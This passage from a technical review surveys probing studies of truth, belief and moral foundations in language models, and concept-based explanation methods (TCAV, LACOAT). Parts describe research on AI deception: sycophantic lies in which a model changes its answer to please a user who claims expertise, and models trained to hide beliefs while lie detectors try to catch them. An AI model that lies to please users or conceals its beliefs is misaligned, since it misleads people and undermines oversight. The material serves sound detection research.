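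The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, probes for plain facts were almost perfect on their own set. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 but performed well in the middle layers. Over the same layers, the general direction described by Bürger and colleagues overtook their polarity direction in the share of truth-related variance it explained. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of this variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling.

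Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. The early layers may encode that Paris and Australia don't go together, and only later layers may combine this with the word "not". A researcher who tested only plain facts would have no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7, since the probes are almost perfect at both.

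Probes did worse on harder statements. Probes for counts over two cities were nearly perfect, perhaps because a model can check two cities without counting. With five cities, a probe reached only 0.82 on its own set, and the two-city probe scored 0.57. Nearly all of this drop had already appeared with three cities. In arithmetic, truth became readable later in the network than it did for facts, and probes got worse with each added operation. A probe trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in activations for plain facts, 1.1% for counts over five cities and 0.5% for three-operation sums.

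The cause of the decline is unclear. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could answer these questions themselves. If a small model doesn't work out $(37 + 15)/(12 - 8)$ while reading the sentence, its activations don't encode whether the statement is true, and a probe can't detect it. This can't fully explain the decline on statements that count over five cities, because a probe trained on such statements did much better than one trained on statements about two cities. The harder statements were also longer, which could have contributed separately.

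Instructions also changed the probe directions. The researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones at some layers. Transfer from arithmetic to these three sets improved. A probe for two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly without the question, averaged 0.96 with it. An unrelated sentence of the same length didn't produce this improvement. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were again close to the original ones. The probes may have been partly detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model was about to give, but Poulis and colleagues didn't test this. In the Gemma models, however, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting.

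### Whether the model's own answer is correct

Most of these probes judge statements that researchers supplied. A user is more likely to want to know whether the model's own answer is right, and a probe that works on supplied statements may not work on those answers. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe by Lee, Seo and Lim scored 0.943 on prepared answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The difference-of-means direction from those prepared answers scored 0.477 on answers the model generated itself.

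Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers to trivia questions. The obvious labels would be "correct" and "wrong", but if wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe could succeed by detecting length. This is why they added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether that word was the right verdict:

| | Followed by "True" | Followed by "False" |
|---|---|---|
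| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

When the four cells have the same number of examples, the answer's length alone doesn't help a probe predict the label, because long answers are as likely to be labelled 1 as 0. The same is true of the answer's style, the question's topic and the added word, so the probe has to detect how the added word relates to the answer.

The researchers trained all the probes on TriviaQA and tested them without further training on HaluEval and PopQA, a benchmark that asks about obscure people and things. LDA was the best linear probe on TriviaQA in every model. Its AUROCs and those of the small neural network were as follows.

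| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Neural network | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | LDA | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | LDA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Neural network | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | LDA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

All of these are above chance, though an AUROC of 0.57 isn't much use for catching errors. As a comparison, Bhandari and colleagues trained neural networks on plain "correct" and "wrong" labels, using the activation at the end of the answer. These networks did better than the four-cell design on TriviaQA itself in the Gemma and Llama models. The four-cell design did better in five of the six transfer tests, scoring 0.65 against 0.54 for Gemma on PopQA. This pattern would fit if the plain labels had let the probes rely on quirks of TriviaQA. However,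 the two designs also use activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where every linear probe beat the neural network. The best was the difference of means, at 0.67, but nobody would have chosen it in advance because it scored only 0.54 on the TriviaQA validation questions. Bhandari and colleagues point out that models often responded to PopQA's ambiguous names by asking which person was meant, and that the study's automatic matching marked these replies as wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because it happened in 16% of Qwen's replies and 22% of Llama's, yet the neural network still beat the linear probes on Llama.

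The neural network outperformed LDA, and Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence that a single direction misses part of the signal. Regularising LDA's covariance matrix made almost no difference, so a poor estimate of it can't explain the gap. But the network may have scored higher because it can combine two pieces of information that are useless separately, a possibility they mention among their limitations. For example, if short answers are correct more often, it can beat chance by predicting 1 for a short answer followed by "True" and for a long answer followed by "False". A linear probe can't do this unless the language model has already combined the two. The design therefore protects against shortcuts like this much better for linear probes than for the neural networks that got the highest scores.

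They also tested how many dimensions the signal needs. In Gemma, they kept only the $k$ of 2,304 directions along which the training activations were largest, then retrained the neural network. With 64 directions, the network kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. PopQA needed about 256 directions, and with 16 the signal was gone. Results from TriviaQA and HaluEval alone would have suggested that a few dozen directions were enough. These numbers are best read as upper limits because the method discards the directions with the smallest activations first, so a signal along just one of those directions would appear to need hundreds.

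### One direction or many

Lee, Seo and Lim describe the signal for factual errors as essentially a single shift between two averages. Their main evidence is that detection falls to chance once they remove the direction of that shift. But the result would look much the same if truth were spread over a hundred directions, because two sets of activations have only one difference of means, however complicated they are. Removing that direction gives both sets the same average score along every direction, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use. The experiment therefore shows that linear probes depend on the shift, but it can't show that the model has a single concept of truth.

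Their stronger evidence concerns the shape of the boundary between true and false. In all nine of their combinations of model and dataset, a neural network performed within 0.002 of logistic regression. Bhandari and colleagues got a very different result, but the two studies used different kinds of text (prepared answers in one, the models' own answers in the other), so they could both be right. Even on prepared answers, the shift depended on the dataset. The directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, and Lee, Seo and Lim suggest that different types of error have their own directions.

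Vicidomini proposes that the number of directions depends on how well the model has learned the facts. Vicidomini took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and used the strongest direction in the differences between their activations. For 45 pairs of well-known facts, this one direction had an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 0.989 for a probe using all the dimensions. On CounterFact, a set of more obscure facts of which the model could complete only 32%, the figures were 0.792 and 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, they were 0.638 and 0.841.

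The mixture is good evidence that different material needs different directions. The evidence about knowledge is weaker, since the gap grew only from 0.051 for well-known facts to 0.062 for obscure ones. The reported figures also don't support Vicidomini's claim that the gap shrinks within each model family as factual knowledge increases. The base version of Gemma-2-2b scored slightly higher on factual knowledge than the instruct version (36% against 34%) but had a far larger gap (0.098 against 0.007). Of the two Granite models, the one with the higher knowledge score also had the larger gap.

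Vicidomini's results show that one direction can appear to be enough because of which token is probed. Vicidomini took the activation from the full stop at the end of each sentence. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that differed between the two sentences, such as "star" or "planet". The average gap between the single direction and the full probe then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, and truth looked one-dimensional in nearly every model. Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the word.

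Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, in fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any of these five types worked well on the others. They also collected sycophantic lies by asking the model a science question, then asking it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted the new answer as a lie if the model switched. Probes trained on the five types did little better than chance on these lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on each of them.

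To find directions of both kinds, the researchers first trained a probe on all the types together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then trained probes on single types using what remained of the activations. These probes were still accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others.

The joint probe could succeed even if the model had no general concept of truth. If there were one direction for facts and a separate one for sycophancy, their sum would score fairly well on both. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because of an experiment in which they added each kind of direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model. The specialised directions raised the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are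 small, and the test contained only factual questions, which may have put a direction derived partly from sycophancy at a disadvantage.

Part of the argument about one direction or many comes from how researchers compare directions. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine similarity by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

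The weighted cosine similarity is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test texts. Suppose the first of two uncorrelated coordinates has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.0001. Probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, but their weighted similarity is 0.998 because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted version explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. A low ordinary cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two probes detect different things, and failed transfer, as with the sycophantic lies, is better evidence.

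### Belief

Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer. The statement is false and the answer is incorrect, but the model isn't lying. A truth probe and a correctness probe should give "Sydney" a low score, while a belief probe should give it a high one. Easy facts don't distinguish the three probes, because the model's beliefs match the labels. A correctness probe could also detect many errors by reading uncertainty, since models are presumably less certain when they are wrong, even if the model doesn't represent its answer as false.

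It isn't obvious how to establish what a model believes, or whether "belief" is the right word. Levinstein and Herrmann reject some well-known arguments that language models can't have beliefs, and regard whether they do as a largely empirical question. They note that a system may need to track the truth to do something else well. But they don't think asking the model is enough, since it may produce a plausible answer that isn't based on any internal record. Behaviour also reveals less about a model's beliefs than about a person's. Someone who keeps buying shares in an index fund shows that they expect it to rise, but a language model only produces text. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) works within this limit by attributing a belief to a model only if its answers to several related questions are consistent. Larger models pass this check more often.

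*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, at least on subjects where one would expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both represented as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

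Truth directions clearly meet the first condition on simple facts. They meet the second only from the middle layers on, at least in the model that Poulis and colleagues studied most closely. Results on sycophantic lies and counting cast doubt on uniformity. In tests of use, interventions by Ying and colleagues had small effects. Tiwari and colleagues got a larger effect by removing features, but only in one model on one task.

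In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the reasoning. When prompts gave 31 ordinary models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a motive to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney's way of confirming the beliefs favoured those visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

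## Probing for moral foundations

Moral probes have no agreed set of correct labels, so researchers first have to decide which moral concepts there are. Many take their list from Moral Foundations Theory. Truth probes mostly avoid this problem because people rarely dispute whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true.

### The theory and its rivals

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed that people judge right and wrong by several separate concerns, each partly innate. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava et al., 2025) summarises the original five, each as a virtue paired with a vice. Care/harm contrasts empathy and protection with causing suffering, and fairness/cheating contrasts justice with exploitation. Loyalty/betrayal concerns allegiance to one's group, authority/subversion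 concerns obedience to norms and traditions, and sanctity/degradation concerns respect for what people hold sacred. Liberty/oppression was added to these five later.

Moral foundations theory divides its six foundations into *individualizing* foundations (care, fairness and liberty), which protect individuals, and *binding* foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity), which hold groups together. In surveys, this distinction predicts people's political orientation.

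The list of moral foundations is not fixed. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* uses Reddit comments labelled with a version that replaces fairness with proportionality and equality and omits liberty. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that there is only one basic concern, perceived harm. On their account, people condemn an apparently harmless act of desecration because they see a victim in it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes Moral Foundations Theory as its framework, reports that the foundations have clearly separable directions inside language models.

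Brain imaging gives some support to both sides. *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation* (2023) found that judgements about all the foundations recruit areas that people use to think about other minds, but each foundation also has its own pattern of activity across the cortex. Probing a language model can show which distinctions in human writing the model has learned, and whether it represents them as one thing or several, but it can't establish which theory is true of people.

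### Detecting that a text is moral

Early studies looked for a single moral axis. According to *Moral Association Graph*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and their colleagues found a subspace that separates right from wrong in an older language model's representations of actions such as killing and helping.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) starts with a simpler distinction, between moral and neutral sentences. It uses 240 minimal pairs, 40 for each foundation, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes on OLMo-2 1B averaged about 95% accuracy across the layers. But a classifier given only the words in each sentence, without a language model, reached 86%, so loaded words alone are enough to classify most of the sentences.

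Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs in which milder words change the moral meaning of an act. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother, or gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. There were four types of pair, in which the moral difference came from the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth were right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the word classifier.

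Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral valence from context. The word classifier is a weak baseline because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated symbols, while a language model represents them as similar from the first layer. Averaged word embeddings would be a fairer baseline. A probe that had learned only to detect unpleasant words could also transfer between types. In the loaf of bread example, though, the unpleasant word ("hungry") belongs to the kinder act. Accuracy was at least 80% on every held-out type, so if that pair is typical of its type, unpleasant words can't be the whole explanation.

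Probes can be equally accurate on two models but differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP blocks each contain 64 small networks (experts), of which 8 process any given token. No expert specialised in morality. Of 1,024 probes on the outputs of single experts, 1,020 were right more than 75% of the time. At their best layers, ordinary probes reached 99.0% accuracy in both models. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, probes on OLMoE failed at a noise level 4.2 times lower, on average, than probes on OLMo-2.

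The gap between the models seems to come mostly from a difference in the scale of their activations. The experts' combined output is about 74 times smaller than the output of an MLP block in OLMo-2, so the same noise is much larger relative to it. In a later test with a separate probe for each foundation, scaling the noise to the size of each layer's activations reduced the gap from a factor of 2.3 to 1.2.

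### Six directions and three possible patterns

A moral-versus-neutral probe can't show whether a model distinguishes care from loyalty. For this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes at every layer, one per foundation, each on 32 of that foundation's pairs. All six reached 100% at their best layer. The more interesting result is how the six lists of weights, scaled to length 1, point relative to one another. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three patterns by their average cosine similarity:

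- In *collapse* it is close to 1, and the model has one detector for moral content of any kind.
- In *isolation* it is close to 0, and the foundations are unrelated concepts.
- In *integration* it lies in between, so the directions are distinct but have something in common.

The average was 0.26 at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B and similar in its other layers, in OLMoE and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), probed in the same way, averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence of integration.

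To see how much the six directions share, add them up and call the direction of the sum the shared axis. The squared length of the sum is six ones plus thirty cosines, or $6 + 30 \times 0.26 = 13.8$. The dot product of any one direction with the sum is $1 + 5 \times 0.26 = 2.3$, if all the cosines are equal. Its component along the shared axis is then $2.3/\sqrt{13.8} \approx 0.62$, and the square of this is 0.38. So 38% of each direction's squared length lies along the shared axis. For $k$ directions with cosine $c$, the share is

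$$\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}$$

Even perpendicular directions have a share of 1/6, or 17%, because each of them contributes to the sum.

| Six directions | Average cosine | Share along the common axis |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0 | 17% |
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral partners | 0.013 | 18% |
| Moral foundations, each with its own neutral partners | 0.26 | 38% |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 | 61% |

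The 38% follows from the cosine of 0.26, so it isn't additional evidence. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the directions span five dimensions, but six directions can span at most five once their average is subtracted, and random directions also span five.

In the last row of the table, six non-moral probes look more alike than the moral ones because they all contrast their concept with the same neutral sentences, so part of each direction points away from those sentences. Pairing each foundation with its own neutral sentences avoids this.

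### What the cosines leave open

The comparison with non-moral concepts is weaker evidence than the 20 to 1 ratio makes it seem, because tense, topic and grammaticality have little to do with one another, whereas the foundations all belong to one domain. Six emotions or six kinds of crime might well have an average cosine of 0.26 too. The result shows that moral concepts are more similar to one another than unrelated concepts are, which is to be expected.

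Another possible explanation, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, is that the shared axis tracks emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than sentences about greeting people. Including a single sentiment probe among the non-moral concepts doesn't rule this out. The study lacks a set of control probes for emotional but morally neutral content, such as grief or good luck, built in the same way as the moral probes.

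The evidence against collapse is also incomplete, because each probe had 64 training examples in 2,048 dimensions, which makes its direction a noisy estimate. If an estimated direction has cosine $\rho$ with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors of different probes are independent, the cosine between two estimates is about $\rho^2$ times the true one. With $\rho = 0.7$, a true cosine of 0.53 would appear as 0.26. With $\rho = 0.51$, a true cosine of 1, meaning complete collapse, would also appear as 0.26. The resampling test doesn't determine $\rho$, because every resampled set reuses the same 32 pairs. Training two care probes on separate sentences would help, because their cosine would show how similar two probes for the same concept can be.

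Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate sentences from hand-written examples, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on OLMo-2 7B with 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosine similarities of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Directions for different foundations within the original dataset, computed by the same method but at another layer, averaged 0.41. A foundation's direction thus seems to resemble those of other foundations in the same dataset more than the direction for the same foundation in the other dataset.

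Low agreement is unsurprising with five scenarios per foundation, and all six cosines were positive. The human-written scenarios also gave directions that resembled one another (0.42 to 0.62), which Reblitz-Richardson counts as a replication. But this analysis compared every foundation with the same neutral sentences, a method that produced 0.53 for concepts unrelated to morality.

### Whether the model's groups match the theory's

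If the model had learned the theory's two groups, directions within a group should be more alike than directions from different groups. At layer 7, the average similarity was 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them. Reblitz-Richardson found no significant difference at any layer, but the test could not have detected one. The theory's split never ranked above fourth, and even ranking first would have given a p-value of 0.10, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three.

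Liberty accounts for much of the mismatch. Its direction is closest to those of authority and loyalty, perhaps because sentences about oppression and sentences about disobedience both describe people with power over others. Without liberty, the published cosines at layer 7 average 0.28 within the theory's groups and 0.24 between them. The average is also higher within groups at the other two layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives every cosine. Five foundations can't produce a significant result either, but the finding of "no evidence of the predicted groups" depends a good deal on including liberty, which the theory added last.

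Reblitz-Richardson instead highlights that a clustering algorithm paired care with sanctity at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. The cosines give little support to this, because care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair at all three of those layers. A clustering algorithm has to put every item in some cluster, so two directions that fit poorly with the rest can end up together.

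The same figures are some evidence against the harm-only account. If the model represented loyalty, authority and sanctity as versions of harm, one would expect the care/harm direction to be the most central of the six. Instead, it has the lowest average cosine with the others at all three layers (0.23 at layer 7, against 0.29 for loyalty and authority). This evidence is weak because Schein and Gray use "harm" to mean something broader than sentences about hurting people, so the shared axis might still be harm in their sense.

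*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* reports a different result. In several mid-sized models, the foundations were most clearly decodable in the middle layers, and their similarities formed a hierarchy consistent with Moral Foundations Theory. That study compared the activations that the texts produced rather than the weights of probes. The two methods can disagree because a probe's weights also depend on noise it has to cancel. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of moral sentences without using the foundation labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. Adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, peaked at 0.03. The foundations can still be decodable, because a probe can use a direction along which activations vary very little.

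### Dilemmas

In many moral problems, two foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, and matched each dilemma with a neutral text. Probes trained to distinguish the dilemmas from the neutral texts averaged 94.2% accuracy. This figure is biased upward because it uses the best of 16 layers for each probe, tested on only about four held-out pairs of texts.

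The next step was to compare each dilemma direction with the directions of its two foundations. These two span a plane. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in that plane, the share of the dilemma direction $w$ that lies in it is

$$S = (w \cdot e_1)^2 + (w \cdot e_2)^2$$

For example, dot products of 0.27 and 0.21 give a share of 0.12. The share averaged 0.118 at each pair's best layer, compared with 0.044 for planes of two foundations not involved in the dilemma, a ratio of 2.7. Averaging over all layers, which avoids picking the most favourable one, gave 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3.

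This is better evidence against collapse than the cosines. If the six directions were noisy copies of one moral detector, we would not expect a care–authority dilemma to lie closer to care and authority than to loyalty and sanctity. The model might only be responding to vocabulary, since a dilemma about a patient in pain shares words with other sentences about suffering, but even then its activations would separate the topics.

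Reblitz-Richardson found that the two foundations contributed about equally to the part of the direction inside the plane, and that about 88% of the direction lay outside it. The paper interprets the equal contributions as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself and has not yet resolved it, and the 88% as features specific to conflict. Neither conclusion follows from these results. A probe's direction summarises many scenarios, so the contributions would also be equal if the model favoured care in half of them and authority in the other half. Much of the 88% could come from style and noise, because the dilemmas are short narratives while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. After Reblitz-Richardson removed everything outside the space of the six foundations, dilemmas grouped with related foundations instead of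 with other dilemmas, which fits the explanation from style. Stories that involve only one foundation would make a good control.

Style also affected how well the original probes worked on the dilemmas. Each foundation's direction carried over to the new style of text, giving a dilemma a higher score than its neutral partner more than 95% of the time. But the cut-offs learned from plain statements did not carry over, so the authority and loyalty probes classified single texts at close to chance.

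### When moral content becomes decodable in pre-training

The developers of OLMo-2 1B published checkpoints from every 1,000 steps of its early training. The last, at step 36,000, came after about 76 billion of the full run's roughly 2.2 trillion tokens. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on all 37 checkpoints and noted when the probes' average accuracy across layers first reached 70%.

| Distinction | Reaches 70% at step | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
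|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral (one loaded word) | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral valence in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical or not | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The second and last columns have the same order, so, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, the steps may only show how easily each distinction can be identified from words alone. They don't establish that the model learns moral words first, moral meaning later and grammar last. The transfer test is more informative about context. Its accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000, when the model had seen less than 1% of its training text.

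Over the same period, the average cosine between the six foundation directions rose from 0.06 to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model arranges its moral concepts before it finishes learning to detect them. The gap is small, since accuracy was already 87% at step 2,000 and 97% when the cosine peaked. Part of the early rise would occur even if the arrangement did not change, because probes that barely work have noisy directions and noise pulls cosines towards zero. The slow decline is harder to explain by noise, because accuracy was steady by then.

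### Other models and other moral theories

These three models come from the same developer and were trained on similar text. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) offers some evidence from elsewhere. Its probes for moral foundations in English and Chinese detected middle-layer representations that the two languages partly share.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, divided morality by philosophical theory. They probed six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters using ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of questions for deontology (rules and duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. Probes trained on one set transferred unevenly to the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, a deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue questions, while a commonsense probe was right on 51% of justice questions, which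 is close to chance. Xu and colleagues argue that probes would have transferred evenly if the models represented morality as a single good-or-bad dimension. But the sets also differ in format, which can also keep a probe from transferring.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between probes predicts unstable answers. In three models, answers to repeated prompts varied more when the deontology and utilitarianism probes made conflicting predictions with high confidence (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36). They did not rule out that hard questions cause both the disagreement and the instability.

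Their own follow-up checks weaken the case further. The probes' predictions on the original test questions correlated poorly with their predictions on paraphrases that kept the same meaning. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about the benchmark's templates. Reblitz-Richardson describes a paraphrase test but did not run it, so the moral-foundation probes might have a similar weakness.

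It is also unclear whether a base model uses the moral information that probes find in it. Reblitz-Richardson removed each foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B and found that this disturbed continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, but did not compare this with removing random directions. *Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, examined how the moral framing of an event changes a model's verdict on it. The framing could be decoded from the pretrained model but had no causal effect on its verdict. In the instruction-tuned version, the same representation did affect the verdict.

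## Explaining a prediction by clusters of word meanings

A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, and its score doesn't show how much that concept contributed to a particular answer. Between 2017 and 2024, several research teams developed methods for explaining a classifier's predictions in terms of concepts. One of them, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), clusters words by how a model represents them in context, then looks for the clusters that mattered to a prediction.

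### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much a concept such as stripes matters when an image classifier recognises a zebra. In their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector $v$. If $z(h)$ is the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network computes from the activation $h$, the sensitivity to stripes is

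$$S = \nabla z(h) \cdot v$$

$S$ is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each probe, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. This test removed a vector for dots that had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

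The researchers also ran a test with a known answer. They added captions to photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on captions with a different error rate. Each network's accuracy on photos without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. The researchers then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the most important pixels. People identified the more important concept from the maps only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

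TCAV gives some evidence that a classifier uses a concept, not just that the concept can be decoded, because the gradient comes from the classifier itself. But the gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes to the activation, and a probe's weights may not point in the direction that stripes actually move it. The analyst also has to choose the concept in advance, and the score describes a whole class of pictures rather than one prediction.

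### How LACOAT works

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) set out to explain single predictions without choosing the concepts in advance. They objected that highlighting important words doesn't show which sense of a word mattered. "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of a tower's name, and the highlighting looks the same in each case.

LACOAT begins by clustering the words of the training texts. It records each word's activation at a given layer, which depends on the context, so "trump" as a verb should end up near other verbs and the surname near other names. Every activation starts as a cluster of its own. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two clusters $A$ and $B$ with the smallest value of

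$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\, \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of activations in $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their average. This is how much the merger would increase the total squared distance between activations and the averages of their clusters. Yu and colleagues kept 400 or 600 clusters, depending on the task, and treated each as a latent concept. To limit the cost, they dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and sampled 20 occurrences of each remaining word.

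The second step is to find the tokens that mattered to the prediction. LACOAT uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced because ordinary gradients can miss an input that clearly matters. Their example is a function $f$ that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

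$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. LACOAT uses a vector of zeros as its baseline and approximates the integral with 500 steps. It then selects the top tokens that make up at least half of the total attribution. If four tokens have shares of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, it selects the first two.

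Dividing responsibility in this way is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but that other sets of axioms do single out the method.

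In the third step, a logistic regression classifier assigns each selected token's activation to one of the clusters. In the fourth step, ChatGPT receives the input text and that cluster's contents and describes what the two have in common.

In one example, BERT, an older language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to classify reviews, labelled a negative film review positive. At BERT's last layer, the prediction depends only on the activation of a special classification token that stands for the whole text, so it is attributed entirely to this token. The mapping classifier assigned the token to a cluster of classification tokens from other reviews. Of five of these reviews picked at random, one said that a film "manages to charm" and another that a film "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT found no clear relation between the five, which Yu and colleagues take as a warning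 that the prediction may be wrong. When they replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the original review, BERT correctly labelled it negative. The new cluster contained reviews that, in ChatGPT's summary, all expressed criticism.

The "concept" that explains this review is a set of similar reviews, so the explanation has little to do with word meanings. Word clusters do appear in earlier layers. In one example from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the most important word initially belonged to a cluster of positive and negative comparative and superlative adjectives. By layer 6, the corresponding cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs.

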